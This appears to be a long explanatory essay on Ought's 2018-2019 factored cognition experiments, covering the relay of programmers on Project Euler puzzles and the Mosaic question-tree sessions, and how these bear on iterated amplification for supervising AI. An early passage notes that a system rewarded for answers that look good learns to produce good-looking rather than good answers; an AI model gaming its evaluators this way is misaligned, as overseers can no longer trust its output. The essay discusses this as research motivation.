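# What Ought's Factored Cognition Experiments Show About Decomposing Hard Reasoning

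## What Ought set out to test

Factored cognition means solving a problem by combining many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking, done by workers who do not see the whole. In 2018 and 2019 Ought, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, ran experiments to find out how well groups of people could solve problems this way. The participants stood in for AI systems that did not exist yet. Each saw a small part of a problem, worked on it for a few minutes and passed on the result. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, had founded Ought to "leverage machine learning to help people think", and Open Philanthropy backed that mission with a $525,000 grant.

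Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the main page of the project, starts from a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could look things up, do some sums, and weigh a few considerations, but you couldn't learn a new branch of physics, so a question about field theories with spontaneously broken supersymmetry would probably be out of reach. In the thought experiment, you can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. The copies are as able and willing as you are and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that you get their answers immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of you. Each copy can then be given 100 copies of its own, which can delegate in turn. The question is which tasks this brings within reach, and which stay out of reach however many layers you add.

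One layer of copies makes 101 workers and about 25 hours of thinking. Two layers make 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours, more than most people work in a year. Three layers make over a million workers and about 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work. Nobody in the tree thinks about anything for more than 15 minutes, though, and it is far from obvious that such short stretches of thinking add up the way bricklaying does. If they do, that much time is enough for almost anything.

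Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses a multiplication problem to show how decomposition works. A worker gets the question "What is 351 * 5019?" in a workspace, the screen where one participant sees one subtask and either answers it or asks further questions. She asks what 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019 are, and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. She then asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5019, and replies with the result, 1,761,669. A different person answers each of her questions. Each question is a self-contained subtask, meaning that someone can answer it without knowing about the other questions or the larger problem.

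In what Ought calls recursion, workers ask subquestions that other workers may split again, forming a tree. Ought's taxonomy also describes a simpler scheme, iteration, in which workers work one after another and each gets the original problem plus the previous worker's notes. Ought tried both with people. It tested iteration with a relay of programmers taking ten-minute turns, and recursion with a web app called Mosaic.

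With no limit on the number of workers, the recursive scheme becomes HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who have the help of further copies, and so on without end. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and Ought board member whose ideas the project set out to test, named it. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as an upper bound on what this kind of delegation could achieve.

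### Why the answer matters for supervising AI

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* describes two obvious ways to train a machine learning system to give good advice on a question like how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social benefit. One is to show the system many tasks along with good solutions, but people have to write those solutions, so the examples are never better than what people can already do. The other is to let the system propose answers and reward the ones that look good. This trains the system to produce answers that look good, and on a question this hard the people giving the reward can't reliably tell whether those answers are actually good.

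Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, tries to get around both problems by alternating two steps. In the amplification step, a person works on a task and can ask a fast AI assistant as many subquestions as needed. The pair is slow but ideally does better than the person or the assistant alone. In the distillation step, developers train the assistant to reproduce quickly what the slow pair did. The person then gets the improved assistant, and the cycle starts again. Each round is roughly equivalent to adding a layer to the tree of copies, but nobody has to run the whole tree, because the trained assistant replaces everything below the top.

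Decomposition is appealing for safety because people supervise the reasoning as well as the final answer. Stuhlmüller argued in the talk *Factored Cognition* (2018) that a bad outcome from such a system would have to result from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed, but added that this is far from a guarantee. A chain of individually sensible steps can still lead to a terrible outcome. Still, supervising the reasoning seemed a better starting point than training on results alone and hoping that the hidden reasoning is sound.

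All of this depends on the amplification step improving on what it starts with. If hard thinking can't be broken into short pieces that make sense on their own, a person with a thousand assistants is hardly better off than a person with none, and distillation has nothing worth copying. So it makes sense to test whether decomposition works before building the AI version.

*What we do and why* (2019) explained that Ought used human participants because machine learning at the time could not do open-ended reasoning. Ought had still tried a small version with a machine, training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to break numerical puzzles such as "How much do all the world's beards weigh?" into subquestions. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

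To use people as stand-ins, Ought idealised them. *Scalable mechanisms* assumes that every worker is well motivated, has only about 15 minutes before leaving for good, and has the same background knowledge as every other worker. Under those assumptions, a worker is like a function in a computer program that takes in text and returns text, with no memory of earlier calls, so organising the group means designing an algorithm. Real participants fit these assumptions only roughly. They differ a great deal in skill, remember what they saw last week, and get tired, which makes it harder to tell why an experiment failed.

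### Three claims that can fail separately

Ought stated its hypothesis in a very strong form, that one simple procedure could do at least as well as any other method on any task, given enough 15-minute contributions. Ought expected this to be false. If it were true, a tree of short-term workers could match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and a large enough group could do, without anyone studying, what people can otherwise do only after years of study. But Ought kept the strong form as a target because searching for such a procedure could turn up methods that scale well in practice, even if they eventually stop improving. In the 2018 talk, Ought also asked a more modest question, whether factored cognition can reproduce what one person can do working over time, for essentially all important tasks.

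In either form, the hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that a decomposition exists, meaning a way to divide the task into pieces that short-term workers can do and that combine into a solution. This is easy to establish for anything a computer can do. According to the taxonomy, workers who can pass each other subquestions and references to material too long for one screen can together carry out any computation, since each of them could perform a single step of a very simple computer. That offers only a little reassurance about tasks like deciding which charity to support, because nobody has a program for them. People make such judgments partly from impressions that they have built up over time and can't fully put into words. The hard part of the claim is whether small, explicit steps can replace those impressions.

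Another claim is that workers who each see little of the problem can work out how to decompose it. Whoever splits a question is under a context limit (a cap on what one worker may see or do, set in minutes or in characters of text) like everyone else. If the worker at the top splits the question badly, good work further down won't fix it. In the 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller proposed delegating this choice too, by first asking "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then asking someone else to carry out the suggested approach. This may well help, but the people who choose the approach also have 15 minutes and a partial view, so they face the same difficulty, hopefully in an easier form.

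The last claim is that decomposed work is efficient enough to compete with undivided work. A natural measure is overhead, the total working time a group needs divided by the time one person needs alone. Ought was willing to consider enormous numbers of contributions because they could later be automated, but the 2018 talk acknowledged limits to this. If the number of steps grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, automating 90% of them can still leave too many to complete. Avoiding this requires replacing whole branches of the tree at once, which is the purpose of distillation. An experiment with human participants has no distillation, and people must do every step, so it can run out of time on a problem that its participants were on course to solve.

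A second distinction, between human and structural limits, applies to all of these claims. A human limit is a cause of failure that better participants, training, tools or task choice would remove. A structural limit would remain even with ideal workers and tools, because the reasoning itself does not split well. If a hospital patient gets the same dose twice because the night nurse couldn't read the day nurse's handwriting, that is a human limit. A printed chart with a box to tick would fix the problem, and sharing the patient's care did not make the mistake inevitable. An example of a structural limit is 500 people each taking one 15-minute Portuguese lesson. However diligent they are and however good their notes, the group cannot replace one person who speaks Portuguese.

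(A determined optimist could object even to the Portuguese example. Give the 500 a large enough book of rules and enough time per sentence, and perhaps the group could hold up its end of a correspondence. At that point the dispute is about cost, and a cost that no tool could bring down is a structural limit too.)

If no decomposition exists, the limit is structural by definition. The other two claims are harder to interpret. Participants may fail to find a good split because they are inexperienced, or because nobody could find it without seeing the whole problem. Overhead may be high because the software is clumsy, or because every worker needs the same background explained before they can do useful work. Counting solved and unsolved problems doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

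### Splitting the work, or splitting the judging

Ought applied the idea in two ways. In factored generation, participants split up the work of producing an answer. In factored evaluation, they split up the work of judging someone else's answers. In Ought's grammar example, participants in factored generation answer the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" with a list, while those in factored evaluation pick the better of two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat". Harder questions require splitting up the judging as well. In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller gave the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One adviser answers that the risks outweigh the benefits, and another that the operation pays for itself within ten years. A layperson can't tell which answer is better, but can tell which of two summaries of a clinical trial is more accurate by looking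 at the trial. Factored evaluation tries to use a chain of subquestions to connect the question people can't judge to questions they can.

### From the first prototypes to the last experiment

In March 2018 Ought published a review of the technical background, then released two prototypes, Mosaic and a command-line program called Patchwork. Around the middle of that year, it reported that it had run only informal trials, with a single user playing every part, and had done no serious testing. In hindsight, it thought it should already have run basic sessions with several people, and it planned some with about five participants. Ought ran group experiments in the second half of 2018 through the programmers' relay and the Mosaic sessions, both of which were examples of factored generation.

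In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, partly because the trees of work in factored generation had grown so large. For most of that year its participants played a game in which a judge with a tight context limit had to choose between an honest and a malicious expert. In the last experiment, participants judged single steps of short arguments about film reviews. Ought ended its work with human participants at the end of 2019 and published the results of that experiment the following January (Ought, 2020). It then turned to Elicit, which was then a forecasting tool. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition and factored evaluation among "yet unproven approaches".

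### What success or failure could have shown

In December 2018 Ought described its early work as "exploratory experiments". Ought ran them to learn how to do such experiments, including which software to build, which questions to pick and which strategies to teach, rather than to produce substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. The near-term goal was for groups to reliably solve "simple" problems in a factored way. In the June 2019 talk Stuhlmüller said that finding a suitable experiment had taken roughly six months. He hoped that another year or so would bring "relatively conclusive evidence" on whether factored evaluation can work, at least for limited sets of questions, but the experiments with people had ended half a year later.

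Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who covered Ought's work in a newsletter, later argued that Ought had tended to choose tests whose success would help build a case that an AI system is safe, and had not looked for tests whose failure would imply that factored cognition can't work. Ought's own planning supports this. *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* proposes five kinds of task, including answering questions about whole books, checking facts, and doing early exercises from a mathematics textbook with workers who have no time to learn the concepts. Ought chose the tasks so that a system that succeeds at all of them could probably solve much more complex ones, given a large enough budget. It gave no matching rule for what to conclude if the system fails.

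A failed test counts against an idea only to the extent that a sound idea would have passed it. Shah did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without additional tricks, such as storing and reusing earlier answers or automating part of the work, but still thought Christiano's scheme might work. On that view, failure at the hardest exercises would not have been very informative. Most of the Mosaic sessions used much easier reading comprehension questions from the SAT (the American college admissions test). One person can answer such a question in minutes, so failure there is more worrying, unless the group ran out of time.

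## Programmers taking ten-minute turns on one problem

The Ought experiment with the most participants in 2018 was a relay. From September to November, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles, each starting from whatever the previous players had left behind. They solved four of the 40 puzzles. Most of the relays stopped after about as much work as one person would have needed to solve the puzzle alone, so it's hard to know whether they would have solved more with extra time.

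The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had been reading Christiano's blog and thought the proposal there would make a good game. In his version, the first player gets a programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email the second player will get. The team might keep a list of jobs at the top of the chain, such as looking into approaches A, B and C, writing a summary of each, and pursuing the most promising one.

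Shlegeris expected splitting up work to hamper some tasks much more than others. He thought building the visible part of a web application would probably take less than twice as long in ten-minute pieces, because the next step is usually obvious. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way without translation software.

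Ben Goldhaber built the game as a web app for Ought and ran the experiment. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got only the problem, a shared Google document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the document and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the Project Euler site can check automatically.

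Players could divide the problem however they liked, or not at all. Ought had built a fixed structure of questions and subquestions into Mosaic, and it wanted to use Relay to see what methods people would come up with without one. Players could look at everything, including the full problem, and their context was limited only by having ten minutes to read and do something useful. Reading alone might take that long on a complex problem, so most players would have to rely on subtasks that earlier players had prepared for them.

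### Four solved problems in 48 hours

In 2020, Ought reported that 103 volunteer programmers had spent 48 hours on the 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. (Its December 2018 figures were slightly lower, at 98 users, 281 attempts and 47 hours, with the same four problems solved.) Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. The average problem therefore got roughly as much time as one person might have needed, and the players had to spend some of that time reading each other's notes.

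Many problems got much less time than the average. In Ought's December count, 25 problems had at least five turns, and the other 15 had four or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes. One problem took 41 turns, about a seventh of all the work in the experiment. The others averaged just over an hour each.

If passing the work along doubled the total time, a 20-minute problem would need four turns to finish and a 90-minute problem 18, so seven turns would be enough only for the easier problems. If it made the work take five times as long, a 20-minute problem would need ten turns and a 90-minute problem would need 45, more than any relay got. At that rate, 40 problems of middling difficulty (say 55 minutes each) would take about 183 hours, almost four times what the players put in.

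The four solved problems are some evidence against the idea that relaying adds almost no overhead. They don't help much in distinguishing an overhead of five from one of 50, since most relays would have run out of turns in either case.

### Shah's forecast

Shlegeris's example puzzle was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to give exactly five cubes. Shlegeris was 75% confident of solving it in five hours. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person. If that person needed five hours, the relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. Ought's whole experiment had fewer than 300 turns.

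Shah's reason was that explaining things would be hard even between two copies of himself, one who knew the answer and one who didn't, and much harder between different people. He guessed that a relay would never solve the cubes puzzle unless one of the players was an expert who could do it in under ten minutes.

(There is a trick that makes this possible. Two cubes contain the same digits exactly when they become identical after you sort their digits, so a program can sort the digits of each cube and count the matches. Someone who spots this has little left to do, and someone who doesn't may spend hours on worse methods. On puzzles like this, a relay can make no visible progress for 20 turns and then finish in one.)

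Shah was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, though he was quite uncertain about the slowdown. He thought the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out a method from the problem statement, and leave later players to program it. He admitted his model left out the clever strategies players might develop with practice, but he expected those to take a long time to appear.

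The forecast was right in direction, since the groups did find the puzzles hard. But Ought's experiments didn't test the 50-fold slowdown, which Shah predicted for a five-hour problem, because their problems were much shorter. If the same slowdown had applied to them, a 20-minute problem would have needed 100 turns, and the four successes would have had to come from players who did most of the thinking in a single turn.

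### Individual relays

The relays that Ought described went wrong in quite different ways, and one of them went well.

| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong in the last decimal place |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a bug in one line |

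Prize Strings is a puzzle about a school that rewards attendance. Brumme's *Problem 191*, one of a series of worked solutions to Project Euler puzzles, gives the rules. A child is on time, late or absent each day, and loses the prize by being late more than once or absent three days in a row. Of the 81 possible records over four days, 43 earn a prize. The task is to count the prize-winning records over 30 days, out of about 200 trillion possible records, which are too many to list.

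But you don't need to list them, because whether a child can still win depends only on whether they have already been late once and whether their current run of absences is zero, one or two days long. That makes six situations, and a short program can update the number of records in each one day by day. A newcomer can understand this almost at once, and can check the program by running it for four days and confirming that it returns 43. Ought's players quickly built on each other's work and had the correct answer after three turns. If one person would have needed at least 20 minutes, the overhead was at most 1.5.

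The Empty Chairs problem got seven ten-minute turns, which was the average number. The players improved a heavily mathematical solution step by step but hadn't finished it when the relay stopped. One person might have needed 90 minutes, so it looks more like they ran out of time than that they failed.

Project Euler's *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009) asks for the area under the blancmange curve that lies inside a certain circle, rounded to eight decimal places. The curve is the sum of infinitely many zigzag lines, each half as high as the one before and with twice as many peaks. The relay's answer was off by only 0.00000001. The players had almost certainly understood the geometry, and the error probably came from approximating the area too coarsely or cutting off the infinite sum too early. Ought counted the problem as unsolved, which is correct by the site's rules but understates how well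 the relay passed on mathematical reasoning.

The longest relay is the most interesting failure. In a step number, such as 45656, neighbouring digits always differ by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The task in Project Euler's *Step Numbers* is to count the pandigital step numbers below 10^40. A program can do this by building numbers digit by digit. Brumme's solution in *Problem 178* tracks the current digit, the number of digits left to add, and which digits have already appeared. It stores the digits that have appeared as a bitmask, a row of ten yes-or-no marks, one for each digit.

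The relay's program also used a bitmask, but one line wrongly marked the number's first digit as not yet seen. The bug was still there when the 41st player finished. By then the group had spent 4.5 to 20 times as long as Ought thought one person would need. Ought said the bug had probably contributed to the failure, and a program of this size and complexity was hard to debug in ten minutes.

For example, the only ten-digit number that qualifies is 9876543210 (the ascending version would start with a zero). A program with the bug doesn't record the first digit, so it treats the 9 as missing and leaves the number out. It still correctly counts any number whose first digit appears again later, so the final total is too low but not obviously wrong.

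Searching for an unknown bug is a poor task for a ten-minute worker because, as one of the players later pointed out, finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program. Someone could have given the next player the much easier task of running the program for numbers of up to ten digits and checking that the answer was 1. The faulty program would have returned 0, so the next few players would have known that it was wrong and had a tiny case to investigate. Ought listed writing tests for subproblems among the strategies that seemed to help. With that habit, the group might well have found the bug, so this failure looks like a human limit. A sceptic could reply that somebody still has to think of the right test, which is easier for a person who has had the whole problem in their head for an hour, and one relay isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

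### Ten minutes of reading

The same player said that when they took over a problem, they could sometimes understand the puzzle and the work so far quickly enough to continue. At other times they found a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases the reading took the full ten minutes, and they didn't even have time to restate the problem for the next person.

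If a turn lasts T minutes and reading takes r of them, T − r minutes are left for new work, so reading alone multiplies the total time by T/(T − r). With ten-minute turns, five minutes of reading doubles the total time, eight minutes multiplies it by five, and if reading takes all ten, no new work gets done. With 30-minute turns, eight minutes of reading would add only about a third to the total time. Shah later said that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems.

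This also means that a relay can get worse as it goes on. Each player adds notes, so the next player has more to read, and a problem that was manageable on the third turn may be hopeless by the 15th unless somebody tidies the notes. The players noticed this and began labelling their notes with square brackets and crossing out text so that others would know what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, they spent several turns tidying the document and writing out clear next steps. At least one group wrote down a policy of using some turns only to organise information. Tidying also uses up turns, and the average relay had only seven.

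The player who had encountered the ten-page documents made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. For one of the puzzles about prime numbers, the group needed a fast primality test, which is code that checks whether a number is prime. The player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The test was a fully self-contained subtask, though nobody had told the players in the relay to create any. The player added that problems couldn't always be split this way.

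At first, the players Goldhaber watched pushed the problem as far as they could and left haphazard notes. Later they developed shorthand and shared strategies. Goldhaber drew a similar lesson from the games and came to think that a good strategy starts by deciding what each piece of work should return to the person who requested it. This is easy for a primality test, because the answer is yes or no, but much harder for a request like "look into this approach." Goldhaber also wanted software that let players hide details and show the next person only what that person needed.

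Better notes and software would reduce the reading time, so some of it is clearly due to human limits. But there must be a minimum, because a new player has to learn something about the problem before they can help with it. Ten-minute turns are fine if that minimum is 30 seconds for most of the useful steps, but they won't work if it's 15 minutes, however good the notes and software are. The primality test and the bug hunt suggest that the minimum varies enormously within a single kind of puzzle, and Ought didn't measure it.

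### Did someone just solve the problems alone?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a much bleaker account in a 2022 essay, based on what a participant had told him. In this account, the shared document was mostly useless. Players spent their turns catching up, repeated each other's work and rarely made progress that accumulated. Eventually one person, supposedly usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

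If this is right, the four successes provide very little support for factored cognition. A relay in which 12 people achieve nothing and the 13th solves the puzzle from scratch only finds a good programmer, and does so slowly. Shah had suggested that something very similar might happen on the shorter problems.

Wentworth's story calls for some caution because he wasn't there. He recalled five-minute turns, though he said he wasn't sure of the length, and the turns were actually ten minutes. He also remembered hearing in the summer of 2019 that the experiment was still to come, but the relay had ended more than half a year earlier. He had long expected this kind of experiment to fail, because he thinks ordinary companies already show how badly people divide up mental work, and he presented the essay as a deliberately one-sided rant.

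Wentworth thought that his story basically matched Ought's published results. The two accounts agree about the messy notes and the time lost to catching up. But Ought describes three players building on each other's work in Prize Strings, and progress accumulating over several turns in Empty Chairs and the step numbers problem. Ought didn't mention a player who kept solving problems alone, but it also didn't describe how most of the solved problems were solved, so a lone expert could have solved the others. There were four successes in total, so "usually the same person" can't refer to many cases.

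Each account may well be true of some relays. A fast programmer could plausibly finish one of the easier puzzles in ten minutes, and reading ten pages of someone else's attempts would waste their time. To find out how often this happened, Ought would have needed to check whether each winning solution used anything from the earlier turns.

### Why the failures are hard to interpret

Ought named several problems with the experiment at the time. The players differed greatly in skill, and some couldn't have solved these puzzles even working alone with unlimited time. So a relay could have failed because of the ten-minute turns or because too few players knew the mathematics.

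Most players also had little practice. To do well in a relay, you have to leave the puzzle in a better state for the next person rather than push ahead on it yourself. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. But the 98 users made only 281 attempts, fewer than three each on average, and a small group did much of the work. So most volunteers probably stopped around the time they would have started to get good at it.

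Bugs were another problem. The players were mostly strangers and couldn't be confident that the code they inherited was correct. They could spend their turn checking it, which left little time for anything else, or trust it and risk building on a mistake. Ought started running the game with small regular teams to deal with these problems, but the results it published in 2020 covered only the original three months.

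The biggest gap is that Ought didn't rigorously test how similar programmers would do on the same puzzles alone, though it had an estimate of 20 to 90 minutes per problem. If those programmers, given the same 72 minutes on average, had solved 35 of the 40, the relay's four would be a terrible result. If they had solved eight, the relay would look about half as good as working alone, which is far better than Shah's forecast for the cubes puzzle. Without that comparison, we can't calculate the overhead for the experiment as a whole. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than the usual way of working, and it allowed that players might improve as they developed strategies.

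Goldhaber was even more cautious. The groups had found the puzzles difficult, but this could have been because of the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else, so he didn't think the results showed much about factored cognition in general. He did value the lessons about designing software and strategies. In its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought recalled the same difficulty with its early experiments more broadly. After a failure, it had been hard to know whether the method itself didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly.

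## Dividing a question into a tree of small questions

Mosaic, the web app for Ought's tree-shaped experiments, gave participants much less freedom than the relay did. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version, which could store a tree of questions but couldn't divide the work among several people. Ought planned to have a human manager do that, but the job was harder than expected. The developer Zak Miller then added an automatic scheduler, which made group sessions possible in late 2018.

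### How Mosaic worked

As in the multiplication of 351 by 5019, participants could answer the question in their workspace or ask subquestions, and each subquestion went to someone who saw none of the tree around it. The answers went back to the workspace where the subquestions had been asked, and a participant there used them to write a reply. This repeated up the tree until the main question was answered. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, put subquestions before the questions that depended on them, and spread the work evenly over the main questions.

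Many questions concern a text that is too long for a workspace, so participants could pass each other pointers, which are references to text that a worker may choose to open. In *Patchwork*, a command-line program that Ought developed alongside Mosaic, a closed pointer appears as a numbered label, and opening it displays the text. A worker in Patchwork can ask a subquestion, write in a scratchpad, open a pointer or reply.

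Workers in Patchwork can also pass on a pointer without opening it, even if it leads to an answer that nobody has written yet. One worker could ask for the population of Norway, then ask a second person to divide the unopened answer by the number of Norwegian dentists, without ever seeing the population. This saves reading, but if the first question fails, the next worker may face something like "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

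Mosaic had two ways to keep the pieces small. One was a time budget, which gave each workspace a fixed amount of time that participants could use working there or pass on to subquestions. A 30-minute budget for the main question was therefore enough for at most 20 workspaces of 90 seconds each. The other was a limit on how many characters of text could enter and leave a workspace.

### A reading question as a tree

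In an invented example, a passage has four paragraphs of about 150 words each. Ines runs a bakery and turns down her brother Tom's offer to lend her the money for a new oven. The question is why she refuses, and the two most tempting options are that she thinks the old oven will last and that she expects Tom to start running the shop.

The worker at the top has 90 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, that is enough for 360 words, so she can't read the whole passage. She has a pointer to each paragraph, and she asks four people to summarise one paragraph each in a sentence. They reply:

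1. The oven in Ines's bakery keeps breaking down.
2. Her brother Tom offers to lend her money for a new one.
3. Ines remembers a boat that her father owned.
4. She tells Tom that the old oven will last another winter.

Judging by these summaries, Ines thinks the oven will last. But the third paragraph also mentions that Tom had lent their father money for the boat, and that within a year Tom was deciding where it sailed. Whoever summarised that paragraph couldn't know this detail mattered. If the worker at the top wonders why the story mentions the boat, she can ask a fifth person what Tom had to do with it, and the answer will lead her to the right option. Otherwise, the group gets the question wrong even though all four summaries are accurate.

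The finished tree has six workspaces and takes up to nine minutes of work. One person could read the passage in two and a half minutes and would probably notice the boat straight away, so the tree takes up to 3.6 times as much working time.

The worker could have avoided the trap by sending the original question along with each paragraph. The person reading about the boat would then have known to look for reasons to refuse Tom's money. But everyone would have had more to read, and the subtasks would have been less self-contained. Vaniver (2019), commenting on Christiano's proposals, saw a general weakness in passing the state of a problem from worker to worker as text, which is inefficient when there is a lot to pass on and inadequate when there is too much to write down.

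Vaniver also objected to the tree because workers in different branches can't talk to each other. A car designer may start by working on each part separately, but then changes the parts after learning what the others require. In the bakery example, the person who read about the loan and the person who read about the boat could have solved the puzzle in seconds by talking, but in Mosaic only the worker above them could make the connection. This looks like a structural limit on trees, though not necessarily on every way of dividing up work. Shared notes would partly remove it, but Vaniver thought they would also weaken the safety case for the scheme, which relies on all communication passing through questions and answers that people can inspect.

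### Seven one-hour sessions

Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions over about two months in late 2018. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy and giving feedback. Ought counted these hours as half of its experimental work in that period and the relay as the other half. Six of the seven sessions used SAT reading comprehension questions, and all but the last had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

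The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to the one-hour limit and thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

These participants could surely have answered SAT questions on their own, so their failures are easier to interpret than failures in the relay, where some of the programmers couldn't have solved the puzzles at all. They also knew the research background and wanted the method to work. If anything, the set-up made the task easier than it would have been for truly isolated workers. With eight people and a tree of 40 workspaces, each person would work on about five pieces of the same tree, and would probably remember some of the passage from one piece to the next.

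In mid-2018 Ought hoped to measure how much harder it is to answer a question when each worker sees only part of it. It wanted to compare groups of isolated workers with one person who breaks down the whole question alone. That comparison would have been very useful, because the group sessions mixed the time spent writing out the tree with the time lost because workers couldn't see all of it. A person working alone still has to type every subquestion and answer, but knows what each one is for. The difference between that person's time and the group's time would therefore show how much time is lost by not seeing the whole. All of the sessions that Ought reported in December were group sessions.

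The scheduler may have left some trees unfinished. In the second session, participants worked on five main questions. Suppose each question needed two hours of work and eight people had one hour each. If the scheduler split their eight hours evenly, each question would get 96 minutes and none would be finished. If the group took the questions one at a time and nobody had to wait, it would finish four.

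### How large was the overhead?

According to Ought, it took at least one to two hours with factored cognition to answer reading questions that take one person five to ten minutes. Ought didn't specify whether this was elapsed time or the participants' combined working time. The difference is large, since seven to ten people were working at once.

| Meaning of "one to two hours" | Working time per question | Overhead |
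|---|---|---|
| Everyone's working time added together | 1 to 2 hours | 6 to 24 |
| Clock time, with the group divided among five questions | 1.4 to 4 hours | 8 to 48 |
| Clock time, with the whole group on one question | 7 to 20 hours | 42 to 240 |

Ought seems to have meant clock time, because it blamed the one-hour sessions for the unfinished questions, which makes most sense if a question needed more than an hour on the clock. Also, if a question took only one to two hours of combined work, the lowest figures, 50 hours would have been enough for 25 to 50 questions, but the groups solved only a few. Discussion and abandoned trees could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. An overhead of about 20 seems a reasonable guess, though it could be much higher because Ought wrote "at least".

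A fixed overhead of 20 would not be a disaster for Christiano's scheme, in which machines eventually do most of the work. It would be much worse if the overhead kept growing as the questions got harder, and the arithmetic of trees gives some reason to worry about that. If every question leads to b subquestions, and the tree has depth d (the number of layers beneath the main question), then the number of workspaces is

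1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

At 90 seconds per workspace, the total working time is as follows.

| Subquestions per question | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 workspaces, 11 minutes | 15 workspaces, 23 minutes | 31 workspaces, 47 minutes |
| 3 | 13 workspaces, 20 minutes | 40 workspaces, 1 hour | 121 workspaces, 3 hours |
| 5 | 31 workspaces, 47 minutes | 156 workspaces, 3.9 hours | 781 workspaces, 19.5 hours |

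An hour of combined work therefore covers only a fairly small tree, with three subquestions per question and a depth of 3. Of its 40 workspaces, 27 are in the bottom layer. With one layer fewer, the participants would have needed 20 minutes, and the overhead on a five-to-ten-minute question would have been two to four times instead of six to twelve. An unnecessary round of subquestions can therefore triple the time. Training could presumably break the habit of asking one, but it can't remove a layer that a harder question needs.

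Trees can also duplicate work, because two people in different branches may unknowingly ask the same question, which two others will then answer separately. Ought's Patchwork addresses this by recording what a person did in a workspace and repeating it when an identical workspace comes up. Mosaic had no such automation, and time budgets would have made it less effective, because a workspace with 40 seconds left is not identical to one with 45. One proposed fix was to round the budgets to the nearest power of ten so that more workspaces would match.

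SAT questions may make the overhead look worse than it would be elsewhere. A person who can read the whole passage in three minutes has little to gain from help, but writing and reading subquestions takes as much work as it would for a harder problem. That work might matter less on a question that takes one person a month, but such a question would probably need a much deeper tree, and the sessions tested nothing that long.

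### Haste, practice and shared rules

The time limit itself seems to have caused some of the difficulty. Ought found that allowing 90 seconds per workspace forced people to divide up the work but also made them frantic, perhaps making the problems harder than they needed to be. It came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and 400 out, which let a participant think about a small piece without rushing and without ever seeing the whole problem.

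Character limits have drawbacks too. A 650-word SAT passage has roughly 3,900 characters, so at 400 characters per workspace, it takes at least ten workspaces to read it once, before anyone combines what the readers found. Each workspace may also take longer than 90 seconds, because participants no longer have a time limit. Switching from time limits to character limits could easily improve the answers while increasing the overhead.

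Ought also wanted a mostly stable group of participants who could get good at decomposing questions and try strategies over several sessions. That again suggests a human limit, since beginners ask poor subquestions and improve with experience. The early rules had made the task harder for beginners by asking them to hold back, for example by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. Ought dropped these rules and let participants do anything the software allowed.

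Participants still needed to agree on how to cooperate. For example, a participant might need only one minute to answer a subquestion that came with a ten-minute budget. They could use the other nine minutes to check the answer, or return them for use elsewhere in the tree. If everyone kept the time, easy branches would use up the budget, but if everyone returned it, mistakes would go uncaught. Participants proposed norms for such cases, and Ought collected them in a shared document, but by December the group still didn't endorse and follow them consistently.

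Better training would help here too, though perhaps not completely. The right choice depends on how useful those nine minutes would be elsewhere in the tree, which the participant can't see. A rule like "return whatever you don't need" will be right on average but sometimes wrong. Because of the context limit, some of that loss would remain even if people followed the rule perfectly.

### Neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard

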